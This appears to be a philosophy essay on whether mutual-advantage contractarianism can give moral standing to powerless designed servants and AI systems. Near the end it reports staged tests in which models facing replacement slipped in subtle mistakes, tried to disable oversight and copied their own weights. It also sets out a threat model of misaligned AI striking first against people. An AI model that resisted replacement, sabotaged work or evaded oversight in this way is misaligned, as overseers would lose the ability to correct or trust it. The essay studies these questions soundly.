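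A new servant has no parents, so if Ada doesn't care about it, its secondary standing depends on strangers. Ada can reduce their concern by building a servant that looks like a filing cabinet and makes no sound, because people respond to faces, cries and a resemblance to children. A toymaker can give large eyes and a whimper to a doll that feels nothing. The doll might then get secondary standing and the servant none, and the theory provides no basis for calling this a mistake.

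A contractarian could reply that many people care about suffering itself and would object if they knew what went on inside the cabinet. Some surely would, but that gives Ada a reason to keep them from finding out. Even if they find out and get her to agree to terms, the terms have to describe the beings they protect, and she can design her next model not to fit the description.

### Insurance against becoming powerless

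The insurance argument does not depend on sympathy. Ada is healthy today, but an accident could leave her unable to work or defend herself. Suppose the chance of this is one in fifty, and the care she would then need costs 1,000 and would be worth 3,000 to her. A premium of 20 would meet the expected cost, and the insurance is worth 60 to her, so she has a selfish reason to join a scheme that looks after people who become disabled. Narveson and other contractarians have used this kind of argument.

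The insurance scheme must pay out after the policyholder has lost her bargaining power. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, observes that this is no special problem for the theory, because justice includes keeping contracts and so must require insurance companies to pay. Ada's debt to Ben after she drugged him had a similar basis, since he had been able to bargain beforehand.

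Sleep is an even simpler case. A sleeping person can't threaten anyone or withhold anything, but as Van Schoelandt says, societies in which people lose their claims to justice every night seem to be very rare. Sleepers can respond to what others did to them when they wake, and everyone has to sleep.

Infants are a little harder to cover by insurance, because adults can't insure themselves against a stage of life they have already passed through. Contractarians sometimes point out that everyone was once an infant, but an adult needs a reason that looks forward, such as wanting her own children to be safe, or wanting the next generation to grow up willing to support her in old age. These reasons cover most infants, because most of them will eventually have bargaining power.

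Gauthier's moral principles don't cover someone born with a disability so severe that she will never be able to contribute. The philosopher Lawrence Becker proposes a mutually advantageous insurance scheme that would give a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that healthy people have no selfish reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Suppose a thousand healthy people, of whom twenty will become disabled, live alongside twenty who are disabled already. If the healthy pay for everybody's care, the premium rises from 20 to 40. That is still less than the 60 the cover is worth to each of them, so they gain from the scheme, but they would gain more from one that left out the people who are already disabled. Equal premiums would be in everyone's interest if nobody knew their own condition, but Gauthier's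 bargainers do know it.

The healthy might include the twenty if they couldn't tell the twenty apart from people who had merely become disabled. Rawls says it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from people who lack the capacities it normally requires, and the risk of mistakes is one reason to agree. Eriksson answers that it is usually rather easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled.

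Insurance gives Ada no reason to protect her servants. She has never been one and never will be, so insurance against being one has an expected value of zero for her. The nearest thing to an exception is the exact copy of Ben as he is after taking the drug. Other people might fear being drugged too and want a rule that protects victims. If no test could distinguish a victim from a manufactured copy, the rule would have to protect both or neither. But if there were ten victims and a thousand copies, protecting the victims would mean paying to protect all 1,010, and the contractors might well choose neither. Ada can also make her servants distinguishable by stamping a serial number on them, and the drug's potential victims would then prefer a rule that excludes the copies because it would cost less.

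Becker also argues that society benefits from providing rehabilitation and accommodations for disabled people, because many of them can then contribute. According to Eriksson, this holds only where the extra contributions are worth more to everyone else than the help costs. A ramp may easily pass that test, but redesigning a whole economy may not. A designed servant doesn't need accommodations, since it is already as productive as its maker could make it. It can't withhold its work, but Ada would lose by giving it that ability. The argument for rehabilitating an injured worker therefore gives her a reason to leave the servant as it is.

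### Trust and taking part

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, think philosophers have created much of the problem by imagining the social contract as a bargaining session. They trace this picture to nineteenth-century legal theory, which held that a contract requires consideration, meaning each party must receive something in exchange. An older idea of contract required only a sufficient cause, such as concern for somebody else. They propose seeing social contracting as a project for building trust. People who can't bargain can still trust others, so disabled people can be active participants in the contract.

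On their account, people contribute to a co-operative scheme without necessarily returning the benefits they receive from one another. When a disabled person entrusts herself to a carer and the relationship goes well, both of them help create a climate in which other people find it easier to rely on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a self-interested person might value this climate because people have to spend less on enforcing agreements when trust is deeper and more widespread.

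Silvers and Francis also question the assumption that justice is mainly about sharing out goods. In *Tennessee v. Lane*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case, two wheelchair users complained that they couldn't get into courtrooms. One of them had been jailed because he didn't crawl back up the stairs after a recess. Such people may want access to the courts before they want a larger share of resources. Access would help a designed servant too, if it could complain. But a servant that can take its maker to court has leverage, which Ada would have to agree to give it.

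Eriksson doubts that the other contractors gain as much from trust as they give up for it. She says that people don't have to be disabled to be trusting, and that disabled people vary as much as anyone else in how much goodwill they show. Contractors who want a trusting society can get most of that trust from people who also produce things. Silvers and Francis could reply that trust means more when it comes from someone who has a lot to lose. That seems right, but the more she has to lose, the more care she probably needs, so the others may still give up more for her trust than they gain from it.

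A designed servant raises a different difficulty, because Ada can make it trust her no matter what she does. The neighbours can learn something about her from Ben's trust, since he would withdraw it if she cheated him, but they learn nothing from the servant's. They might worry that cruelty to servants will make her harsher towards them, which would give them a reason to want her to be kinder. But they would gain better relations among themselves, and that doesn't show that Ada owes the servant anything.

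Silvers and Francis want more than this. They say that contracting should treat each party as "in some broad sense being a chooser" and as a source of moral and political claims. If that respect is due to a being whether or not its trust is useful, a servant capable of choosing has standing. But that standing depends on respect, which Gauthier's bargainers don't begin with. Silvers and Francis also acknowledge that the requirement of consideration protects excessively generous people from promises that ignore their own interests. A servant designed to give everything for nothing is an extreme case of such a person, and a court following the older idea of contract, which required only a sufficient cause, might enforce its promise.

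Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, instead draws on Rawls, who says that each person has a claim to justice simply as a person, but also seems to follow Hume in confining justice to people of roughly equal ability. Stark reconciles these ideas by arguing that personhood gives everyone a claim to justice, while reciprocity governs only how people who can co-operate share what they produce. What society owes to people who can't co-operate is then a separate question of justice, which the principles for co-operators needn't answer.

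On the reading of Rawls that Stark defends, a disabled person has standing whether or not she contributes, and so would a servant that counted as a person. But Stark doesn't offer this reading as a way to fix mutual-advantage theory, since it gives bargaining power no role.

### A convention that protects the powerless

Peter Vanderschraaf has made the most ambitious attempt to include the powerless without adding moral premises. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that critics have read an unnecessary contribution requirement into mutual-advantage theory, and he develops the argument in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). Such theories usually say that people who follow the rules receive the benefits of co-operation and people who break them lose those benefits. Someone who can't pursue her interests at all neither follows nor breaks the rules, so the theory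 leaves open what she should get unless we add that only contributors may receive anything.

Vanderschraaf thinks justice consists of conventions. A convention, for him, is an equilibrium in a situation that has several, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. In some of these situations people's interests partly conflict. Two musicians who can't practise at the same time both want a timetable, for instance, but each may prefer a different one. He uses a game to show that one possible equilibrium protects people who can't contribute. In each period:

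1. The game pairs every member of the community with a new partner, and chance decides who is active and who is inactive.
2. In a pair that can produce something, an active member acts as provider. She produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner.
3. An active partner can accept the offer or reject it. Rejecting it destroys the good, and both get nothing.
4. An inactive partner can do nothing, so she gets whatever the provider chooses to give her.

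The game goes on indefinitely. Providers have to offer half to anyone who is innocent and nothing to anyone who is guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, even a generous one.

Sharing benefits today's providers because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. Suppose the value of a share of the good is the square root of its size, so the first half matters more than the second. The whole good is worth 1, and half of it is worth about 0.71. A provider who gives half to an inactive partner loses about 0.29, and the partner gains about 0.71. Someone who spends equal time in both positions averages about 0.71 if everyone shares and 0.5 if providers keep everything.

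Vanderschraaf also considers someone unlucky enough to meet only inactive partners whenever she is a provider. Eriksson reports that she still benefits from the sharing rule if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. The square-root example gives the same figure if she provides whenever she is active and receives whenever she isn't. Sharing gives her about 0.7071 in every period. If providers kept everything, she would get 1 when active and nothing otherwise, so sharing is better for her if she is inactive more than $1 - 0.7071 = 0.2929$ of the time.

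Punishment deters cheating. A provider who refuses to share with an inactive partner gains 0.29 once. She then counts as guilty, so innocent providers offer her nothing and active recipients reject what she offers, and she loses 0.71 in each of these encounters. A person who is inactive all her life never offers anyone too little, so she always counts as innocent and the rule protects her too.

The economist Robert Sugden describes a simpler game with the same idea in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019), based on collections that British working-class communities held for sick workmates before the welfare state. In each period one worker falls sick at random, and the others decide whether to contribute. They contribute only for workers in good standing, and a worker who fails to pay when the rule requires it loses good standing until she makes a required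 payment. To include people who can never pay, the group treats them as always in good standing.

Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the sick worker's by 3. If two of the ten can never contribute, an able worker on average contributes in nine periods out of ten and receives seven contributions in the tenth. She gains 2.1 and loses 0.9 per period, for a net gain of 1.2, whereas she would gain nothing if there were no collections. The inclusive rule can therefore be an equilibrium that leaves every able worker better off, if the game is likely enough to continue. If six of the ten couldn't contribute, the other four would only break even.

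But the able workers could also exclude the two who never pay. Each would then contribute in only seven periods out of ten and receive just as much when sick, so her net gain would rise to 1.4. Eriksson mainly objects that Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would choose the inclusive rule, or punish one another for breaking it, when they would all gain more by excluding the two.

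A defender could say that Vanderschraaf doesn't need to explain this. Both rules leave contributors better off than having no rule, so both count as mutually advantageous, and he claims only that the theory *allows* the inclusive one. Eriksson replies that rational egoists wouldn't choose the worse of two bargains for themselves. Vanderschraaf also criticizes Gauthier for bringing in elements of a different theory of justice by building property rights into the baseline. Eriksson argues that dropping the contribution requirement because its results are unpalatable does much the same thing. Eriksson (2024) considers a range of replies to the vulnerability objection and still finds none that solves the problem.

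Sugden accepts that the inclusive rule can last but denies that it is mutually advantageous between those who can help and those who can't. Hume's two farmers might agree to help with each other's harvests, but neither would agree to this with someone who couldn't help in return. Sugden thinks people are more likely to include such a person once the practice exists, because it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". He would call the resulting duty one of humanity rather than justice, and he doesn't see why the name should matter to anyone.

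### Adding servants to the model

A designed servant doesn't fit any of the roles in Vanderschraaf's game. It produces goods like a provider, but Ada decides how to divide them, so it is in the position of an inactive recipient of its own product. If the convention counts servants as members of the community, they are all innocent, because none of them has ever offered anyone too little, and any owner who leaves them with nothing is guilty.

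Such a convention might even be easier to afford than one that supports people who can't work. Suppose each servant makes 100 for its owner and decent treatment costs 10. The owner still keeps 90, which is much more than she would have without the servant. Vanderschraaf suggests that his theory may be too inclusive, since without a contribution requirement it might oblige people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He could presumably add designed servants to this list.

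But the punishments that support this convention could also support the opposite one. The folk theorems of game theory show, roughly, that people who expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain a very wide range of behaviour as an equilibrium. Owners could treat anyone who pampers her servants as guilty and refuse to trade with her, on the ground that she leads other people's servants to expect better treatment or makes the neighbours feel bad. Slaveholding societies enforced similar rules against people who sheltered runaways. Owners who follow the harsh convention keep all 100, so they have no selfish reason to replace it with the gentle one.

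Sugden's psychological explanation gives the servant somewhat better prospects, because it doesn't require the gentle convention to be the owners' best option. People who already help a neighbour born with a disability might come to feel that they should help a suffering servant too. It is harder to extend that feeling to the servant, though, because the neighbour is obviously one of them and nobody makes a living from excluding her.

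### Possible, but not guaranteed

Van Schoelandt, who builds on Vanderschraaf's work, separates three objections that critics tend to conflate: that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect vulnerable people, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

One model in which people protect the vulnerable is enough to answer the claim that mutual advantage can't protect them, and Vanderschraaf provides one. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual-advantage theorists can't guarantee this protection, and concludes that they must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. He treats the charge that protection is improbable as a subject for research into what makes people vulnerable and what makes others more or less likely to include them.

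Research of this kind might produce encouraging results for disabled people, since most people risk becoming disabled, and better technology or workplace design can let many more disabled people contribute. It looks less promising for designed servants, whose makers profit from their vulnerability.

But the designed-servant argument doesn't depend on how likely protection is, because it concerns what Gauthier's theory *permits*. Showing that people could have agreed to protect Ada's servants doesn't make her conduct wrong in a society where they haven't. Only a guarantee of protection would do that, and Van Schoelandt says these theorists can't provide one.

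He is right that we shouldn't expect a theory of justice to protect everyone no matter what the facts are. For example, any plausible duty not to hurt the servant depends on a fact about the servant, namely whether it can be hurt. But in each of these repairs, its protection depends at least partly on facts about other people, such as whether they find the servant appealing or which rule they enforce. Those facts could change overnight without any change in the servant or in how much it suffers.

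Even under a protective convention, the servant might not be owed protection. Van Schoelandt notes that receiving the benefits of justice is different from being owed them, and that critics may object even if vulnerable people receive a fair amount. Suppose the owners adopt the gentle convention and Ada breaks it. The other owners can complain, since they kept their side of the arrangement and she didn't, but it is less clear that the servant can. If all the owners later agreed to switch to the harsh convention, none would be cheating the others, and an account of justice based on their conventions would leave the servant no rule to appeal to.

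| Repair | What it assumes | Does a designed servant meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Someone with leverage cares what happens to the being | Only by luck, and its maker can design away much of what prompts concern |
| Insurance | Contractors might end up in the being's position | No |
| Rehabilitation | Helping the being to co-operate brings others more than it costs | No, because it already works without an agreement |
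| Trust | The being's trust is worth something to others | Hardly, if it trusts them however they behave |
| Stark's reading of Rawls | Persons have claims whatever they contribute | Yes, if it is a person, but the assumption isn't Gauthier's |
| Convention | Contributors adopt and enforce a rule that covers the being | Possibly, though its makers gain more from a rule that leaves it out |

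## Replacing bargaining power with another ground of standing

All of these repairs keep premise (1), that we owe nothing to a being without leverage, and rely on someone with leverage to protect the servant. The critics reject (1). They think a being can have a claim on us because of what it is like, even if it can do nothing to us and withhold nothing from us.

Buchanan, in the article Farrelly reprints, calls this kind of theory subject-centred. Ada can make a servant with no bargaining power, but if rights depend on needs and the servant has needs, it still has a claim on her.

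She could try to escape this duty too, by leaving out whichever feature the theory relies on. If that feature is the capacity to suffer, a servant built without it has no pain to be protected from, whereas a servant built without bargaining power can still suffer. This is an advantage of basing standing on suffering, but "subject-centred" theories disagree about which feature matters.

### Equal status and Noah's Ark

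Kymlicka appeals to equal moral status. On this approach, people matter equally before they agree to anything, and imagining a contract is only a way of working out what their equality requires.

Barry calls his alternative "justice as impartiality". He wants to distinguish sharply between terms that self-interested people would accept for mutual advantage and terms that can withstand impartial appraisal. One way to test for impartiality is Rawls's "original position", an imagined meeting at which people choose principles from behind the veil of ignorance. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry suggests that the meeting could include representatives of all sentient beings, none of whom would know their own species. He argues that being unable to negotiate doesn't exclude animals, because Rawls includes day-old infants, who can't negotiate either. He adds that nobody ever attended such a meeting,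 since it is a method of moral reasoning.

Suppose the representatives of Ada and her thousand servants have to decide whether Ada may leave a servant in severe pain for a year to save a penny. None of the representatives knows which of the 1,001 they will turn out to be. A representative would have to be reckless to allow it, even if Ada had only one servant. The servants' lack of bargaining power makes no difference, because no representative can take advantage of it.

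The method works less well for deciding whether Ada may make servants. Cats and fleas exist whatever rules we adopt, but whether any servants exist could depend on the rules. If the representatives are sure that they will exist, they may choose rules so protective that Ada makes no servants. Some philosophers would include everyone who *might* live, but it is hard to say what a representative should want for someone who may never exist. So the Ark is more useful against premise (4), about how Ada may use a servant, than against premise (3), about making one.

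Representing a being doesn't require treating it exactly like a human. David Richards, another contract theorist, excluded animals partly because he thought moral principles must apply in the same way to everyone represented. Barry replies that people who don't know their own nationality could still choose a rule that gives them stronger duties to their fellow citizens. They could likewise choose a rule that protects servants from pain without giving them a vote.

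Barry doubts that we learn much by asking what rules we would choose if we might be a human, a cat or a flea. We would still have to compare the sufferings of different species, which is the hard part. And anyone who includes the designed servant among the beings we might be has already decided that its interests count.

### Suffering or a sense of justice

Barry would give standing to every being that can suffer, whereas Rawls bases standing on more sophisticated abilities. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that we owe justice to those who can give it, and leaves open whether we owe it to others as well. In *Political Liberalism* he makes two "moral powers" necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of co-operation, apply them and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and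 rationally pursue a conception of one's own good.

These tests give different answers about servants that all lack leverage:

| Servant | Test of sentience | Rawls's two powers |
|---|---|---|
| Can suffer, but can't understand fair terms | Included | Not a full member, though Rawls thinks we owe it compassion |
| Can suffer and has both powers | Included | Included as an equal |
| Can't suffer, but has both powers | Left out | Included as an equal |
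| Can't suffer and has neither power | Left out | Left out |

Rawls also thinks people's willingness to do their part depends on others doing theirs. Lister argues that this doesn't let bargaining power back in, because someone who is unable to reciprocate shows no disrespect, unlike someone who is unwilling. Lister also limits the condition to duties of fair sharing. Duties not to kill or torture don't depend on reciprocity, and neither does a duty to save someone's life when that takes little sacrifice. On this view Ada may not torture the servant in the first row, whatever it can do in return. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* presents the same argument as a way to reconcile reciprocity with a subject-centred ethic.

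### Owing a share to something that feels nothing

The third row is the most surprising. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend it at length in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that a system with no subjective experience could in principle have both moral powers, and that we would then owe it justice as a fellow citizen. They don't think any current AI system has these powers, or that future systems will develop them unless someone deliberately builds them in.

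Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider each part of Rawls's first moral power separately. Understanding and applying principles of justice are cognitive skills, which don't obviously require feeling. It is harder to see how a machine could act *from* those principles rather than just in line with them. Their answer is that Rawls includes this requirement because he worries about citizens who comply while it suits them and will defect when the balance of power shifts. Committed citizens keep to fair terms even when cheating would benefit them. Engineers could build a system with that disposition and test it, for instance by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

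The second power requires a view of what is worth pursuing, which needn't mention pleasure or pain. An artist may care only about her work and not about her own happiness, and Rawls's state may not tell her that this isn't a conception of the good. An unfeeling system might similarly devote itself to scientific inquiry. It could use income to buy computing power, and legal rights would protect its research from interference.

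Suppose such systems have worked alongside people, kept all the rules and helped to produce a surplus. Then people tell them they will get none of it because they have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think people could impose these terms only on those who have no say. Such terms violate Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, which requires those who propose terms to think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, rather than under domination or manipulation.

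Ada's treatment of her servants fails this test too. The argument does not require the systems to be able to strike or retaliate. Rawls places reciprocity between altruism and mutual advantage, and Gauthier's theory has no basis for claims based on reciprocity in this sense. A constrained maximizer also keeps terms when cheating would benefit her, but only with partners whose co-operation she needs.

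Opponents can accept this account of co-operation and still deny the conclusion. The argument shows that a system doesn't need experience to keep fair terms, but it might need experience to be wronged by unfair ones. If it feels nothing, withholding its share will frustrate its plans, but it is hard to see how that is bad *for it*, just as losing isn't bad for a chess program. The example of the artist doesn't settle the matter, because she is conscious and cares about her work, even if she doesn't care about being happy.

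Wrongly granting standing to AI systems could leave people much worse off. Suppose ten people and ninety unfeeling systems together produce 1,000 units of goods. If fair shares are equal, the systems receive 900. If nothing is at stake for them, the ten people have given up most of what they could have used to relieve hardship. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, assume that human-like standing requires at least the potential for consciousness. They warn that we might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to have no experiences.

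Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have two main replies. The first is that philosophers disagree about welfare, and a liberal state shouldn't impose one side's answer. On some theories, achieving your aims is good for you whether or not you feel anything. The second is that it would be insulting to inspect the inner lives of would-be citizens before granting them equality, especially since humans have so often excluded one another by denying that some group could reason.

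The second reply is persuasive when nobody knows what a system feels, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar stipulate that their systems feel nothing, so there is nothing to inspect. The first reply is also less neutral than it looks, since giving the systems 900 units overrides the view of citizens who reasonably believe that an unfeeling being can't be wronged. The paper therefore seems to make a better case for giving the benefit of the doubt to a system that might feel than for owing anything to one we know feels nothing. A critic of Gauthier can avoid this dispute by using the servant in the second row, which passes both tests.

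Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think equal standing would mean identical rights. For example, "one person, one vote" is hard to apply to a being that can copy itself at will. They cite *Zoopolis* (2011), in which Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson take a similar view of animals and defend different kinds of political standing for them within a liberal democracy.

Rawls's test still leaves Ada a way out. The second power includes the capacity to *revise* one's conception of the good, and she could make a servant that can never want anything except to serve her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a related objection, that a trained system isn't really the author of its own values. They answer that upbringing shapes people's values too, and that a system could later revise its values as people do. This is a good answer for a system that can revise its values, but a servant whose devotion Ada has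 made permanent lacks the second power, so Rawls's test doesn't require her to treat it as an equal.

### What Schwitzgebel and Garza require of a maker

Schwitzgebel and Garza try to rule out this kind of design. They argue that "human-grade" AI, which deserves as much moral consideration as an ordinary human being, is possible. Their argument does not specify what moral standing depends on. Their premises are that if one being deserves more consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them, and that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any relevant way.

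They propose four policies for designers, as guidelines that allow exceptions:

1. **Precaution.** Don't do anything that would be heinous according to any reasonable moral theory with substantial support among well-informed people.
2. **The excluded middle.** Don't create an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve human-like consideration.
3. **Self-respect.** Give a human-grade AI an appropriate appreciation of its own value and moral status.
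4. **Openness of values.** Give an AI that can reflect on its values as humans do enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

The third policy is a reply to Steve Petersen, who sees nothing wrong in making servants that enjoy their work and would still choose it after careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza borrow a talking cow from Douglas Adams that wants diners to eat it. They stipulate that the cow has broadly human abilities, which makes it the diners' equal. It is therefore mistaken in thinking that its life matters less than their dinner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the people who designed it to think this.

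Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who comes to want whatever his owner wants. If his owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to share those preferences. Schwitzgebel and Garza think someone so dependent on another person's whims can't do the independent thinking about what to value that self-respect requires.

A space probe is a harder case for Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its makers design it to fly into the Sun, gathering valuable data and feeling intense joy as it dies. A human scientist might reasonably give her life for such a mission, so the probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with a second probe that has the same final thoughts and feelings, but grew up among other robots, encountered different ways of life and eventually chose solar science. They think the second probe's choice is more fully its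 own. The first probe never had a chance to want anything else, and the fourth policy would require its makers to give it that chance.

Ada's devoted servant violates the third and fourth policies if it has human-like abilities. She might respond by making it less able to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that a designer who does this should also leave out pleasure, pain and conscious thought, or risk making something whose status is unclear. That leaves her a choice between an equal that can reject her values and an entity that gives us much less to worry about. They admit that the equal would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wisest never to make one.

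If Ada follows the fourth policy, her designed servant may reconsider its devotion and decide to stop working for her. Being able to stop would give it something to withhold. The policy also avoids much of the difficulty about creating someone who would not otherwise exist. A cow with self-respect might have to be a different cow, but Ada could give her existing servant time to reconsider its values. If she refuses, it has a complaint about how she treats it, whether or not it can complain about being made.

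### What the critics have to assume

Ada can ask why she should follow any of these policies, and contractarians will again object that the answer already assumes morality. Kymlicka begins with equal status and Barry with impartial appraisal. Even an egoist behind the veil of ignorance would protect servants, but Ada knows she isn't a servant. She needs a reason to set that knowledge aside, and the obvious one is that everyone's interests deserve equal concern, an assumption Gauthier set out to avoid.

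Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge a related problem. Rawls thinks justice arises among people of roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate the rest, which helps explain why accepting it is in their interest. Artificial persons might not need to co-operate with us, so they might lack this reason to accept justice. With a designed servant, Ada is the one who lacks this reason, because she can dominate the servant. The servant could have both moral powers and a full claim to justice, but Ada would gain nothing by honouring that claim.

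Critics can reply that the original position was not meant to persuade Ada. Lister reports that Samuel Freeman distinguishes the motives of the imagined parties, who pursue their own ends, from those of the citizens who use the original position. The citizens already want to act justly and are trying to work out how.

They can also question whether Gauthier has justified morality. He offers more than the explanation of people's behaviour that Barry found in Hume, since he argues that it is rational for people of similar power to restrain themselves. But a justification of how Ada treats her servant should offer the servant a reason too, and the only one Gauthier could give is that it has no way to make her stop. If his reasons are addressed only to those strong enough to be worth bargaining with, he has explained only the part of morality that requires them to keep faith with one another.

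A contractarian will object that "justify it to the servant too" is itself a moral demand. It is, and the critics can't derive it from Ada's self-interest. But the designed-servant argument only has to assume that the servant's pain counts for something, not that it counts equally. A contractarian who won't assume even that has to say that Ada has no moral reason to spend a penny to prevent a year of severe pain for the servant if nobody with bargaining power minds.

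## Whether AI systems make the argument practical

Ada's servants are imaginary, but AI systems are the obvious candidates for real ones. To fit the argument, a system must be useful and have interests, so that someone could wrong it. It must also be unable to withhold anything or retaliate, and its makers must have chosen to leave it that way. At present we can be confident only that some AI systems are useful.

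### Useful systems with uncertain interests

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats an AI system as property, which its owner may copy, change or delete at will. To show how valuable this property can be, they cite a model announced in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

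It is much harder to say whether such a system has interests. Philosophers disagree about whether a being needs feelings to have interests, and Salib and Goldstein add that scientists disagree about where consciousness comes from. On some theories, consciousness comes from the way information flows through a mind, so a computer might have it. On others, it comes from quantum effects in living brains or from having a body, so today's systems probably don't have it. Whether a given system can be wronged may therefore depend on which theory is right.

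We can observe an AI system's goals more easily than any feelings it may have, but evidence of goals doesn't settle whether anything is good or bad for the system. Asking it doesn't help much either, because its makers can train it to claim feelings or to deny them.

Anthropic has taken some precautions in case its models have interests. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end conversations in rare cases where users were persistently abusive. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and described the change as a safeguard that was easy to adopt in case they did. In earlier tests, one of the models had avoided harmful tasks and shown what looked like distress when users kept demanding them. A system that suffers might well behave like this, but so might an unfeeling one that has learned from human writing and been trained to refuse such requests.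 A few months later Anthropic also promised that when it retires a publicly released model, it will keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

These policies show that one maker takes the possibility seriously, but they aren't evidence that the models have interests. If the models have none, premise (5) of the argument doesn't apply to them.

### Whether a permitted refusal is leverage

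AI models often refuse requests, which might suggest that they can withhold something, but Claude may object on grounds of conscience and isn't supposed to bargain. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says the model may decline a task it judges seriously unethical, even if Anthropic asks for it. Anthropic also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, and warns against using refusals as leverage for wider influence. It acknowledges that Claude can't quit as a human employee can, and doesn't get paid.

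A being gains leverage from refusing only if the refusal depends on how others treat it and deprives them of something they can't easily replace. A model that won't help build a bomb refuses whether its owner is kind or cruel, so the owner gains nothing by being kind. Ending an abusive conversation does depend on how the user behaves, but it gives him only a small reason to be civil, because he can start a new conversation straight away.

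The model has even less leverage over its maker. Suppose it refuses work worth 100 a year to Ada, and training it to stop refusing would cost her 4. In the earlier bargaining example, a worker got half of what it would cost to compel him, so this model could get 2. If the same training also works on a thousand copies, it costs 0.004 per copy, and each copy could get 0.002.

Ada might leave the refusal in place because she cares about the model or because her customers do. This gives the model some protection, but only while they care. The refusal would become leverage if she couldn't remove it without ruining the model's work.

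Some AI systems have acted against their makers' wishes. Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models then slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms for overseeing them, or copied what they took to be their own weights to outside servers. These were staged tests, but they suggest that makers can't assume their systems are powerless.

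But an agent that can do harm has leverage only if it can anticipate what people will do and adjust its behaviour accordingly. An agent that breaks into computers however people treat it is like the epidemic in the earlier example, and the sensible response is to contain it. Salib and Goldstein think today's systems already have a good deal of the ability to anticipate and adjust, but still class them as "low-power" because people can reliably control them.

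### Who made them powerless

Part of AI systems' powerlessness comes from the law. As Salib and Goldstein explain, an AI system can't make an enforceable contract, so anyone who makes a deal with it can break the deal without penalty. If the other side does pay, the system's owner can take the payment. The owner can also forbid the system to make deals at all and threaten to delete it if it disobeys. These rules follow from treating software as property, not from any intent by legislators to keep AI systems weak, but they work much like the laws that returned runaways to their masters.

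The rest comes from the makers' deliberate choices in training. A company that trains its model not to resist retraining has tried to remove a kind of leverage the model might otherwise have had. Its main reason is usually safety. Nobody knows how to ensure that a system will pursue the goals its designers intended, and a system with the wrong goals might do enormous damage if it can't be corrected.

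This is a better motive than wanting free labour, and it may well justify making a system that can't resist. But premise (4) is about how the maker may use the system afterwards. A zoo has good reason to cage a tiger, but that doesn't excuse keepers who hurt it. A critic of Gauthier can therefore approve of the company's caution and still say that the company would wrong a system that can suffer if it used that system without limit.

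### A reason to bargain

If an AI system did acquire leverage, Gauthier's theory would no longer exclude it. The system wouldn't have to feel anything, as long as people could gain from mutual constraint with it. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar position by asking how the law could protect people from AI systems.

They are interested in systems of "moderate power", which might escape human control but would run a real risk of losing if they tried. These systems are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want them to. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system can't achieve its goals if its owner deletes or reprograms it, so it has a reason to strike first.

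Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between people and AI. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

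This is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that kept Ada and Ben armed, so both sides attack and get 1000 each when they could have had 3000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

The choice of game matters a good deal. Salib and Goldstein say they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. They accept that relations between people and AI might have a different structure.

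One remedy would be to give AI systems rights against the worst treatment, such as a right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals. These are close to the limits that Gauthier's critics want to put on Ada. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a transfer of 1500 from people to the AI when it submits, which raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1500 and lowers people's payoff from 5000 to 3500. The AI now does better by submitting than by fighting, which would get it 1000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3000.

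This solution is fragile. Call the payoff from a one-sided attack $T$ and the transfer $t$. The AI obeys only if $t$ is more than 1000, and people accept the arrangement only if $T - t$ is more than 3000. Both can be true only if

$$T > 4000.$$

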